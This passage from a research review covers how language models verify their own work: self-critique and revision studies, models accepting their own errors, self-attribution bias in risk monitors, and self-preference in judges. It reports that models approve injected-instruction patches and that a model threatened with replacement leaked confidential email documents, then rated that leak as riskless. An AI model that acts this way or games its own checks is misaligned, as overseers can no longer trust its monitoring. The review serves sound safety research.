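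*From Small to Large* suggests saving money by consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. That would work for the 60 unstable errors in this example but miss all 40 stable ones, because a model that gives the same answer every time doesn't appear uncertain. It would be better to catch unstable answers cheaply with two or three samples, and also send a different model some of the unanimous answers, chosen by how much harm an error would do. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) describes a simpler way to divide the sampling, in which several models each supply an equal share of a fixed number of samples and the system votes over all of them or computes their semantic entropy.

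### Agreement about answers and agreement about actions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program can grade. An agent's actions are harder to compare because two commands can look different but delete the same branches, or differ by one character and delete different ones. A program would have to group commands by their effects, as semantic entropy groups sentences by meaning. Several safe actions may also be reasonable at the same point, so a rule of abstaining on disagreement could stop the agent unnecessarily.

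Some of the measures stop being useful if the checker gives a verdict instead of proposing its own action. Two checkers that can only answer "allow" or "block" always agree when both are wrong, so Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for any pair. The developer has to measure how often both are wrong at once.

The nearest evidence on safety comes from Hossain and colleagues, who also tested judges on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 71% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote scored 68%, below the average judge. Adding other models raised the vote to 71%. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels, because people also differ on which of two responses is better. The judges were also comparing pieces of text, not deciding whether to let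 a command run. How often models make the same factual mistakes may be a poor guide to how often they misjudge the same commands. For example, two models with quite different knowledge may both assume that "clean up old branches" includes the ones on the server.

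## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers

In self-verification, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, whereas a vote among samples doesn't examine any individual answer. In the *self-critique loop*, the model also criticises and revises its answer until it finds nothing more to change or reaches a limit. Both methods can handle essays, programs and other work that is hard to compare by vote, but they fail if the model can't recognise its own mistakes.

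In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *FindTheFlaws* that people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. A person still made the final judgment. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trained the model on the revisions. Self-Refine (2023) repeated the criticism and revision several times without any training.

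Huang and colleagues (2023) then found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites arguments that some of the earlier gains had depended on an answer key. A loop that checks each answer against the key can stop as soon as the answer is right, but a deployed system has no key, so it risks changing a right answer to a wrong one. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which often correct mistakes before they give an answer, and newer experiments count the right answers that revision makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects.

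### What revision repairs and what it spoils

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without any new information. The tests covered reading comprehension, school mathematics, and cause and effect. If *A* is the share of first answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell. It had started with 89% right, so the low harm rate applied to many more answers. Revision corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. At those rates, revision helps only if the model starts below about 87%.

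The more accurate a model is, the fewer of its right answers it can change to wrong ones before revision lowers its score. It may also correct a smaller share of its errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy on 500 mathematics problems corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8%. Li suggests that the errors of stronger models are "deeper", but the DeepSeek model corrected only five of about 30 errors, which is too few to establish a difference. At that accuracy and correction rate, revision would lower the DeepSeek model's score if it made more than about 1.1% of right answers wrong.

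In Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Some gains were large. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 17% to 43%, although it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. A starting score of 17% is very low for this model, so revision probably repaired incomplete or badly formatted answers as well as faulty reasoning.

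Pressing a model harder to find fault can make its answers worse. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. The more forceful instructions added more spoiled answers than corrected ones. Repeating the check can have a similar effect. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flagged more of their wrong answers in later rounds but left far fewer of their right answers alone, so the loop spoiled more answers than it corrected.

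Revising only some answers avoids part of this harm. Zhang trained classifiers to use features of the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which ones to revise. But on the questions about cause and effect, a classifier for another Qwen model blocked revisions that would have raised its score from 56% to 84%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory.

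Revision works much better when the model can test an answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues gave five newer models SAT problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies every clause of a logical formula. An answer is easy to check by substituting the values into each clause. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors and changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice reasoning tasks, the same model corrected its answer on 12.75% of questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 13.25%.

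In that wider set of reasoning tasks, revision helped more on task types that two other models had rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with drawing a second sample, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

### A model's own errors in medical images

Many answers can't be tested by substitution. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about medical images, where the evidence is visible but the model has to interpret it. They tested six small open-weight vision-language models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. Each model answered a question, then received the image, the question and its answer in a fresh context and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

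On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. This miss rate was higher than the false alarm rate, the share of right answers they rejected, in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. In a comparison of checking methods, models giving these ordinary verdicts accepted about 73% of wrong answers and 84% of right ones. The miss rate and false alarm rate added up to 89%, close to the 100% at which a verdict carries no information.

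Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were lenient towards all errors or especially towards their own by having every model judge every model's wrong answers, without revealing which model had written them. They adjusted the 122,364 judgments statistically for how lenient each verifier was in general and how convincing each model's errors were to the others. All six verifiers still showed *own-error dependence*, a greater tendency to accept their own wrong answers. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for their own errors. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models, those ratios correspond to accepting 78% and 93% of its own.

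A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong, which could explain part of this. Jin and colleagues tested that on 1,200 answers, half of them right. Averaged over the six verifiers, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.0. The difference ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma-4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4. The evidence that models favour their own wrong answers is therefore much firmer than the evidence that this preference is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

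Hiding the answer from the verifier didn't solve the problem. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter scoring of 1,503 errors, the new attempt was right only 8.3% of the time. Most of these errors therefore came from how the model read the image.

Changing the image affected the verifiers' judgments of right and wrong answers to a similar degree. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. Some replacements may have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the verifiers overlooked the relevant detail. In a separate test on 194 cases, marking the relevant part of the image did not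 clearly improve results.

A verifier that accepts wrong answers does more damage when the system uses its verdict as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which the model received the verifier's verdict and explanation and answered again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

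These rates may not apply to larger models or other subjects. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, five vision-language models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones.

### Replacing a verdict with a measurement

Jin and colleagues' repair, *MirageCheck*, uses the same model but replaces the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrower one about what the image shows. It examines only answers that the ordinary check has accepted. Suppose a model looks at a chest X-ray and answers that the patient has pneumonia at the base of the left lung:

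1. **Contrast.** In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it answers that fluid has collected around the lung. Another call receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that could separate them, such as whether the sharp corner at the outer base of the lung is visible or filled in.
2. **Measure.** A new context receives only the image and that question. It records that the corner is filled in.
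3. **Bind.** A further call receives this observation and the two answers in random order, without learning which came first. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. Here it chooses fluid, so the system withdraws its acceptance of pneumonia.

The second answer helps decide what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote against the first. When Jin and colleagues let the model see both answers while it examined the image, false acceptance rose by 3 points. Leaving out the Contrast step raised it much more, from 53% to 72% on a subset of one dataset.

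Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the strongest competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer. (Their averages by dataset imply a larger reduction of 19.4 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%.) The same averages imply that MirageCheck also rejects more right answers, about 38% compared with 16% for an ordinary verdict. It still separates right answers from wrong ones better than random rejection would, but it takes about nine model calls per answer.

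Extra computation might explain some of the improvement. Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts, and the vote accepted more wrong answers. But they set the temperature to zero, where repeated calls usually return the same verdict, so the other eight verdicts may have added little information to the first.

In the five-turn loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. It cut the share of initially wrong answers that ever led to a false acceptance from 87.7% to 42.7%. It therefore kept the loop from doing harm, but didn't make it a good way to correct errors, because rejecting an answer didn't give the model the knowledge it needed to find a better one.

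### What a model can recognise without correcting it

A model can accept most of its errors and still give useful warnings. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, showed it each of its answers for a yes-or-no verdict, then asked for a second answer. It accepted 68% of its wrong answers, about as many as the medical models did, but it also accepted 98% of its right ones. Its rejections were therefore much more informative:

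| Check | Accepts, of right answers | Accepts, of wrong answers | Acceptance multiplies the odds of a right answer by | Rejection multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical models, ordinary verdict | 84% | 73% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Medical models, MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B on trivia | 98% | 68% | 1.4 | 16 |

Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time, so about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. A system could reasonably abstain on those questions or look up the answers, but it should put little trust in the answers Gemma accepted. With MirageCheck, acceptance is better evidence that an answer is right, but rejection is still about as weak a sign that it is wrong, because MirageCheck also rejects many right answers. The tasks and models differ, so the table can't be used to predict how MirageCheck would do on trivia.

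Gemma's second answers raised its accuracy to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of these changes produced a right answer. Gemma was also better at detecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at detecting its own. The measure *d′* shows how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, with zero for guessing. Gemma scored 1.67 for its own answers and 2.57 for the most plausible substitutes.

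Some of this judgment forms before the model reads the request for a verdict. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's hidden states at the line break right after the answer. Among wrong answers, the probes predicted whether Gemma would reject the answer with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence. When they replaced Gemma's internal representation of the answer with an average, Gemma lost nearly all of its ability to detect errors. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability.

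The score of 0.958 is for predicting Gemma's verdict, and an accurate prediction won't expose a wrong answer that Gemma is going to accept. Predicting which errors Gemma could fix was harder. Among the 856 wrong answers that it changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance. For a smaller Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.774. A developer with access to hidden states could use such a probe to decide when to try a revision, but with an AUROC of 0.614, many revisions would still fail.

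Other models hold the knowledge to correct an error but don't use it on their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Some were as simple as stating that 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's response) / (success rate when it is in the user's message)

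A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when an error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a fall from 80% to 28% on the same errors is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors but usually didn't without the added word.

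Every case in that benchmark contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how many right answers a model would make wrong if a deployed system always added "Wait". Zhang's results give reason to worry about that. The inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh context can remove the obstacle of having the work in the model's own turn, but the models still caught few natural errors in these tests. The medical models also judged their errors in fresh contexts, and they accepted most of them.

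Models also apply different standards to their own work. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then set tasks such as describing the user's apartment. Each model audited its own response for claims that the facts didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same claims independently and agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample of 400. It classified 35% to 49% of each model's claims as unsupported.

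The models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, while the outside judge flagged 48.7% of them. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims, compared with the judge's 43.1%. With only 12 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. But the interval makes a strong positive correlation unlikely, and a developer would need one to choose a model by its self-reports.

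The audit was more useful within most of the models. It ranked a model's worse responses above its better ones with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83, and the AUROC was above 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. Kimi's audit was probably too strict and Qwen's too lenient, but a developer can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each model, which still requires some labels from outside the model.

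### Training a model to judge its own solutions

Outside labels can also improve the judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to assess their own solutions to mathematics problems. Each model wrote several solutions per problem, and a program marked them by comparing the final answers with an answer key. The researchers then showed the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and rewarded it for correct verdicts, but not for solving problems. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models only to solve problems. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps.

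The solving scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The verdict scores are for judging solutions by another model:

| Model size (parameters) | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to verify | Verdicts, before training | Verdicts, after training to solve | Verdicts, after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
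| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify improved the verdicts of all three models. It also made them about as good at solving problems as training to solve did, and their solutions were shorter, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens (word fragments). Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise when a solution was going wrong and so spent less effort on empty checks.

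They also conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to verify solutions. The results for the two smaller models support that, but the largest model's verdict accuracy rose 4.4 points from training to solve and 5.0 from training to verify. The difference between the two kinds of training may therefore shrink in larger models.

The researchers also discarded from the training data any problem on which every solution was wrong, because such problems were probably too hard for the model to learn from. That is sensible for training, but it removes many of the self-consistent errors, which a conservative mode most needs to catch. The results show that training can make a model better at judging its answers to problems it sometimes solves, but not whether training helps with problems it never solves.

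Training can also reduce the self-correction blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained mistakes and corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76%. Most instruction datasets contain almost no such corrections, since people usually write and prefer polished answers.

### New evidence and second opinions

A *second opinion* is the same judgment made again, with the same knowledge and the same reading of the question. A check brings *new evidence* when its result doesn't depend on how plausible the answer seemed. Running code, measuring an object and substituting a value into an equation can all provide such evidence. It can come from information the model already has. In the SAT problems, the model was given the formula at the start but could still work out something new by testing each clause.

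In some fields, a model can't produce the missing evidence by thinking. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions about its own claims, answers those questions separately and then revises. The error rate on molecular formulas fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%, and on crystal structures it went from 5.8% to 6.0%. Correction with tools worked, because the tools supplied reference values the model didn't have.

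The evidence also has to settle the point in dispute. Jin and colleagues tested five models on claims about whether a region of a medical image lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no added fact, 44% with an irrelevant coordinate (such as the region's vertical position for a question about left and right), and 57% with the coordinate that answered the question. The models still failed in many cases when they had the deciding coordinate, so new evidence helps only if the model can use it.

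MirageCheck tests an answer with a question that could prove it wrong, so it is a stronger check than a second opinion, but the same model still has to read the image. If the model consistently misreads the feature in question, it will probably make the same mistake in a fresh context. A separate instrument or a program that measured the feature would offer better protection.

The same model can still make a better checker when it has tools. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. Comparing attempts can reveal a disagreement that isn't visible in any single attempt. A checker can also focus on one claim instead of the whole task, and test it by looking up a source or repeating a calculation. The proposer had the same tools but may never have used them on the claim that mattered. This fits Ma and Zhang's finding that writing programs corrected more majority answers than further reasoning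 did.

Under the definition in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a coding agent verifies its work only if, after producing it, the agent obtains outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Running a test or querying a service counts, but an unsupported statement that the work "looks correct" does not. A narrow test counts as evidence only about the property it tests.

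Passing such a test can still give false confidence. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose programs passed the agents' own checks and then failed an independent evaluation, which led the researchers to analyse 249 failed attempts. An agent that misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into its test, so the program's output is evidence about the wrong question.

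The agent asked to "clean up old branches" could make this mistake. Asking the same model whether the deletion seems reasonable would give a second opinion, while listing the latest changes on each branch would give new evidence and might show that a colleague was working on one of them yesterday. A test that the branches no longer exist would pass even if the user had meant only the copies on their own machine, so the agent would have to ask the user what they meant.

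## Experiments on how a model's own work is presented to it

A model's verdict on a piece of work can depend on where the work appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* measures this by keeping the work the same and changing only how the model receives it. The bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. Errors missed for this reason are easy to catch, because the model can already recognise them and the developer only has to ask in a different way.

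### Three ways to ask for a rating

Suppose the agent that has to "clean up old branches" writes a command to delete branches from the shared server, and the developer wants the model to rate the command's risk from 0 to 10. The ratings here are invented.

- In the same-turn format, the user asks for a command and a rating together. The agent writes the command and adds, in the same reply, that the risk is 2.
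- In the next-turn format, the agent writes the command and ends its reply. The user then asks how risky the command was, and the agent answers 3.
- In the fresh-context format, a new conversation opens with a user's message that contains the request and the command and asks how risky the command is. The model answers 8.

In the same-turn and next-turn formats, the command is in one of the model's own turns, so the model appears to have written it even if nobody says so. In a fresh context, the command appears as text the user has pasted in.

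The experiments also vary who did the work. In an *on-policy* test, the model judges work it has just produced, while in an *off-policy* test it judges fixed work from another source. To use the fixed work in the next-turn format, the researchers insert it into the conversation as if the model had written it.

The study covers ten models by its own count, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. For the code-correctness task, the models wrote patches (changes to existing code) for real software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark and rated how correct the patches were. The benchmark's tests determined which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, to ensure there were enough faulty patches to judge.

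For the code-risk task, they added comments to the code, written as if by its maintainer, with instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a database query that an attacker could alter. They kept only the patches that carried out these instructions, so every patch contained a vulnerability. The model then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch.

The computer-use tasks took place in text. One set had 200 prepared scenes. Half contained phishing or scam emails, and the rest contained anything from fake virus warnings to ordinary system notices. In another task, an assistant under threat of replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

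### What happened to the ratings

On the code-correctness task, ratings in a fresh context separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so about one pair of a working and a failing patch in 100 came out in the wrong order. In the same-turn format, 11 pairs in 100 did. (The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about which model gave these ratings.)

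The drop matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that the checker wrongly rejects 5% of working patches. The miss rates would then be:

| Format | AUROC | Failing patches accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 5% |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 46% |

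Real ratings on a ten-point scale won't follow bell curves exactly, so these percentages are only a guide. But the fall in AUROC does show that the ratings didn't all rise equally. Failing patches gained more than working ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that. If every rating had risen by two points, the patches would have stayed in the same order, and the developer could have raised the threshold by two points.

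In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch written in response to an injected instruction if the context implied that the model had written the patch. In the email task, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 in a fresh context but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the documents. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common. The computer-use analysis excludes cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. Some of those responses would stop the harm in a deployed system, so the shifts in ratings may somewhat overstate the danger.

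### Why position mattered more than words

Telling the model who wrote the work had little effect. The researchers presented insecure patches in a fresh context and said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention who had. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across these conditions. Risk ratings dropped much further when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it.

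Tsui's work on the self-correction blind spot may explain why a sentence such as "you wrote this" in a user's message does so little. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui averaged the difference between the hidden states at the end of an error in the model's response and those at the end of the same error in the user's message. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an error in its own response made the hidden state more like the one for a user's error, and the model corrected more errors. A difference computed from school mathematics problems also worked on other datasets, so it seems to represent whose turn it is, regardless of content. Adding "you wrote this" to a user's message doesn't change whose turn the work is in.

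Varying Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the code-risk task did not consistently change the bias. The researchers suspect that the format causes the bias, not a lack of deliberation. Where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, it may have done so by making the exchange look less like a model judging what it has just written. Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot seems to conflict with this result, but Tsui counted corrections that the models made without being asked. A model that readily corrects a slip while working may still be lenient when asked to rate the finished result.

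However, telling a model who made a piece of work can bias the score it gives. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and the models then scored their own and one another's selections. A selection labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than one labelled as the choice of "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. The difference was in the same direction for all ten models.

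The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.4 is about 7% of a seven-point scale, while half a point out of ten is 5%. Story ingredients also have no right answer, so there is less evidence to weigh against the label than there would be for an insecure patch. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving authorship out of the checker's instructions.

### Why tests on other models' work hid the problem

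When the patches came from another source, the same-turn and next-turn formats both had an AUROC of 0.99. The model also rated its own patches reliably in a fresh context. Ratings became unreliable only when a patch was the model's own work and appeared in the model's own turn. The researchers infer that models somehow recognise their own output, because a badly worded prompt would have distorted the ratings of anyone's patches.

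Developers often test monitors on a fixed collection of examples, which is cheaper than generating new ones and makes results easier to compare. On such a test, all three formats could have looked equally good. A developer might then choose the follow-up question, because it is simple to build and can reuse computation from the agent's conversation, and set a threshold that is too lenient for the agent's own work. The arithmetic of released errors already showed that a monitor must be tested on the proposer's own errors. These results show that the test must also present those errors in the same format as the deployed system.

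Off-policy tests can mislead in other ways. Some ratings shifted substantially on the 200 computer-use scenes, even though all the scenes were prepared in advance. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, implying that the model had written the essay made the average rating more lenient for three of ten models and stricter for the other seven, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3. A developer who relied on that test might conclude that most models are harder on their own work.

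### Moving the check to a fresh context

*Self-Attribution Bias* proposes copying the transcript and the action into a new context and asking for the rating there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question because the model has to process the text again. The study's tasks were also short, and none involved an agent working through many turns or a system that compresses long transcripts. The researchers had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions of their own accord. The size of the bias in long, realistic sessions is therefore unknown.

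Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews in old and new conversations directly. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them:

| Review | Planted errors found | Share of reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 27% | 32% |
| Original conversation, one review | 28% | 26% |
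| Original conversation, second review | 23% | 21% |

Only the advantage of a fresh context over the second review was statistically clear. If a developer wants the model to look again, a new conversation is probably better than the old one, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats a single review in the old one. The evidence is weak in any case. The fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean, and Song excluded one run whose records could not be trusted. The errors were also planted, and *Self-Attribution Bias* suggests that the difference would be smaller for errors the model didn't make.

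### Preferring one's own text

Self-attribution bias changes a model's rating of a piece of work even though the work itself hasn't changed. *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others, and it can appear even when nothing in the conversation reveals the author. A fresh context doesn't necessarily remove self-preference, because the text is the same.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those written by people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with this ability. On one of two datasets, swapping the labels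 that named each summary's source reversed the preferences of both GPT models. The correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive word likely. Most of the models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and the strength of this preference generally didn't depend on whether the model had written the response. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so favouring low-perplexity text would make it appear to favour its own. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only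 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate merit from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was right about 97% of the time. Yet when its own solution was wrong and the other right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both can be true because a strong model's solution is seldom the wrong one of the pair. Such a judge works well for choosing the better answer on average, but it does badly when the model's own answer is wrong, which is when a checker is needed.

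Much of that remaining preference may have nothing to do with authorship. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how strongly the judge preferred the replacement. In the paper's version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average 54% probability of being better than the alternative, compared with 34% for other models' wrong solutions. That leaves 20 points for self-preference, though from only 20 problems. Across all the paper's experiments, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

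Their result makes models look less biased, but not better at checking. Hiding the author won't help a judge that can't tell a right solution from a wrong one, because it will miss the error whoever wrote it. Reasoning before the verdict is also a less certain remedy than it first appeared. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more.

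Replacing the checker with a sibling may not remove the preference either. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same models score them. They fitted an equation of roughly this form, leaving out terms for the kind of quality being rated and for random error:

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model)

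Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. The estimate of γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so both overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An effect this size can change the order of two closely matched models in a ranking, but in a checker that only allows or blocks proposals, it would matter mainly for those near the threshold.

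### Asking for an honest report in the same conversation

OpenAI has developed a design in which the model answers and then, in the same conversation, receives a request for a *confession*, a report on whether the answer followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model can't protect its score by hiding a shortcut. The model also has the whole exchange in its context when it writes the confession, whereas a checker in a fresh context has only what the developer copies into it.

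*Self-Attribution Bias* mentions confessions as a technique that implies authorship, the condition in which its models became lenient. Rewarding honesty may counteract that leniency, but the study didn't test this. Even an honest model can report no fault if it believes its wrong answer. In training, a grader that overlooks an error may also reward a confession that omits it. In the case of the branches, a confession might reveal that the agent never checked whether anyone was still using them, but it would be much less likely to reveal that the agent had misunderstood which branches the user meant.

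### Which errors a fresh context can catch

A fresh context helps when the model can recognise an error but doesn't do so in its own turn. That was true of most of the misses in the patch experiment, but the experiment was an unusually favourable case. A model that can sort its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 could write several and keep the one it rated highest, so it would seldom need to submit a bad patch when it could write a good one. These patches were probably easier to judge than most real work.

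In other experiments, models caught far fewer of their own errors in a fresh context. The medical models in the previous section still accepted most of their wrong answers, and Tsui's models caught few of their natural errors when these appeared in a user's message. Tsui treats the number caught as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Another prompt might have exposed some of the rest, and the models may have been unable to recognise others at all.

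A developer can measure the difference for a particular agent by collecting its real mistakes and having the checker judge each one twice, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh context. If the checker rejects a mistake only in the fresh context, it missed the mistake in the original conversation because of the format. If it accepts the mistake both times, the developer needs a checker with different knowledge, or evidence from outside the model. For example, if the agent underrated the risk of deleting the branches because it had already issued the command, a fresh context could correct that, but it probably wouldn't correct a misreading of "clean up".

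## Coding agents whose actions a second configuration approves

Coding agents at first asked people to approve their actions, and people soon stopped paying attention. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Users were still willing to refuse, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but so many small requests had probably worn them down. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

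Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a separate model call that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The call runs outside the agent's conversation, which should prevent most self-attribution bias, but it can't correct a misreading of the user's request that both configurations share.

### What reaches the classifier

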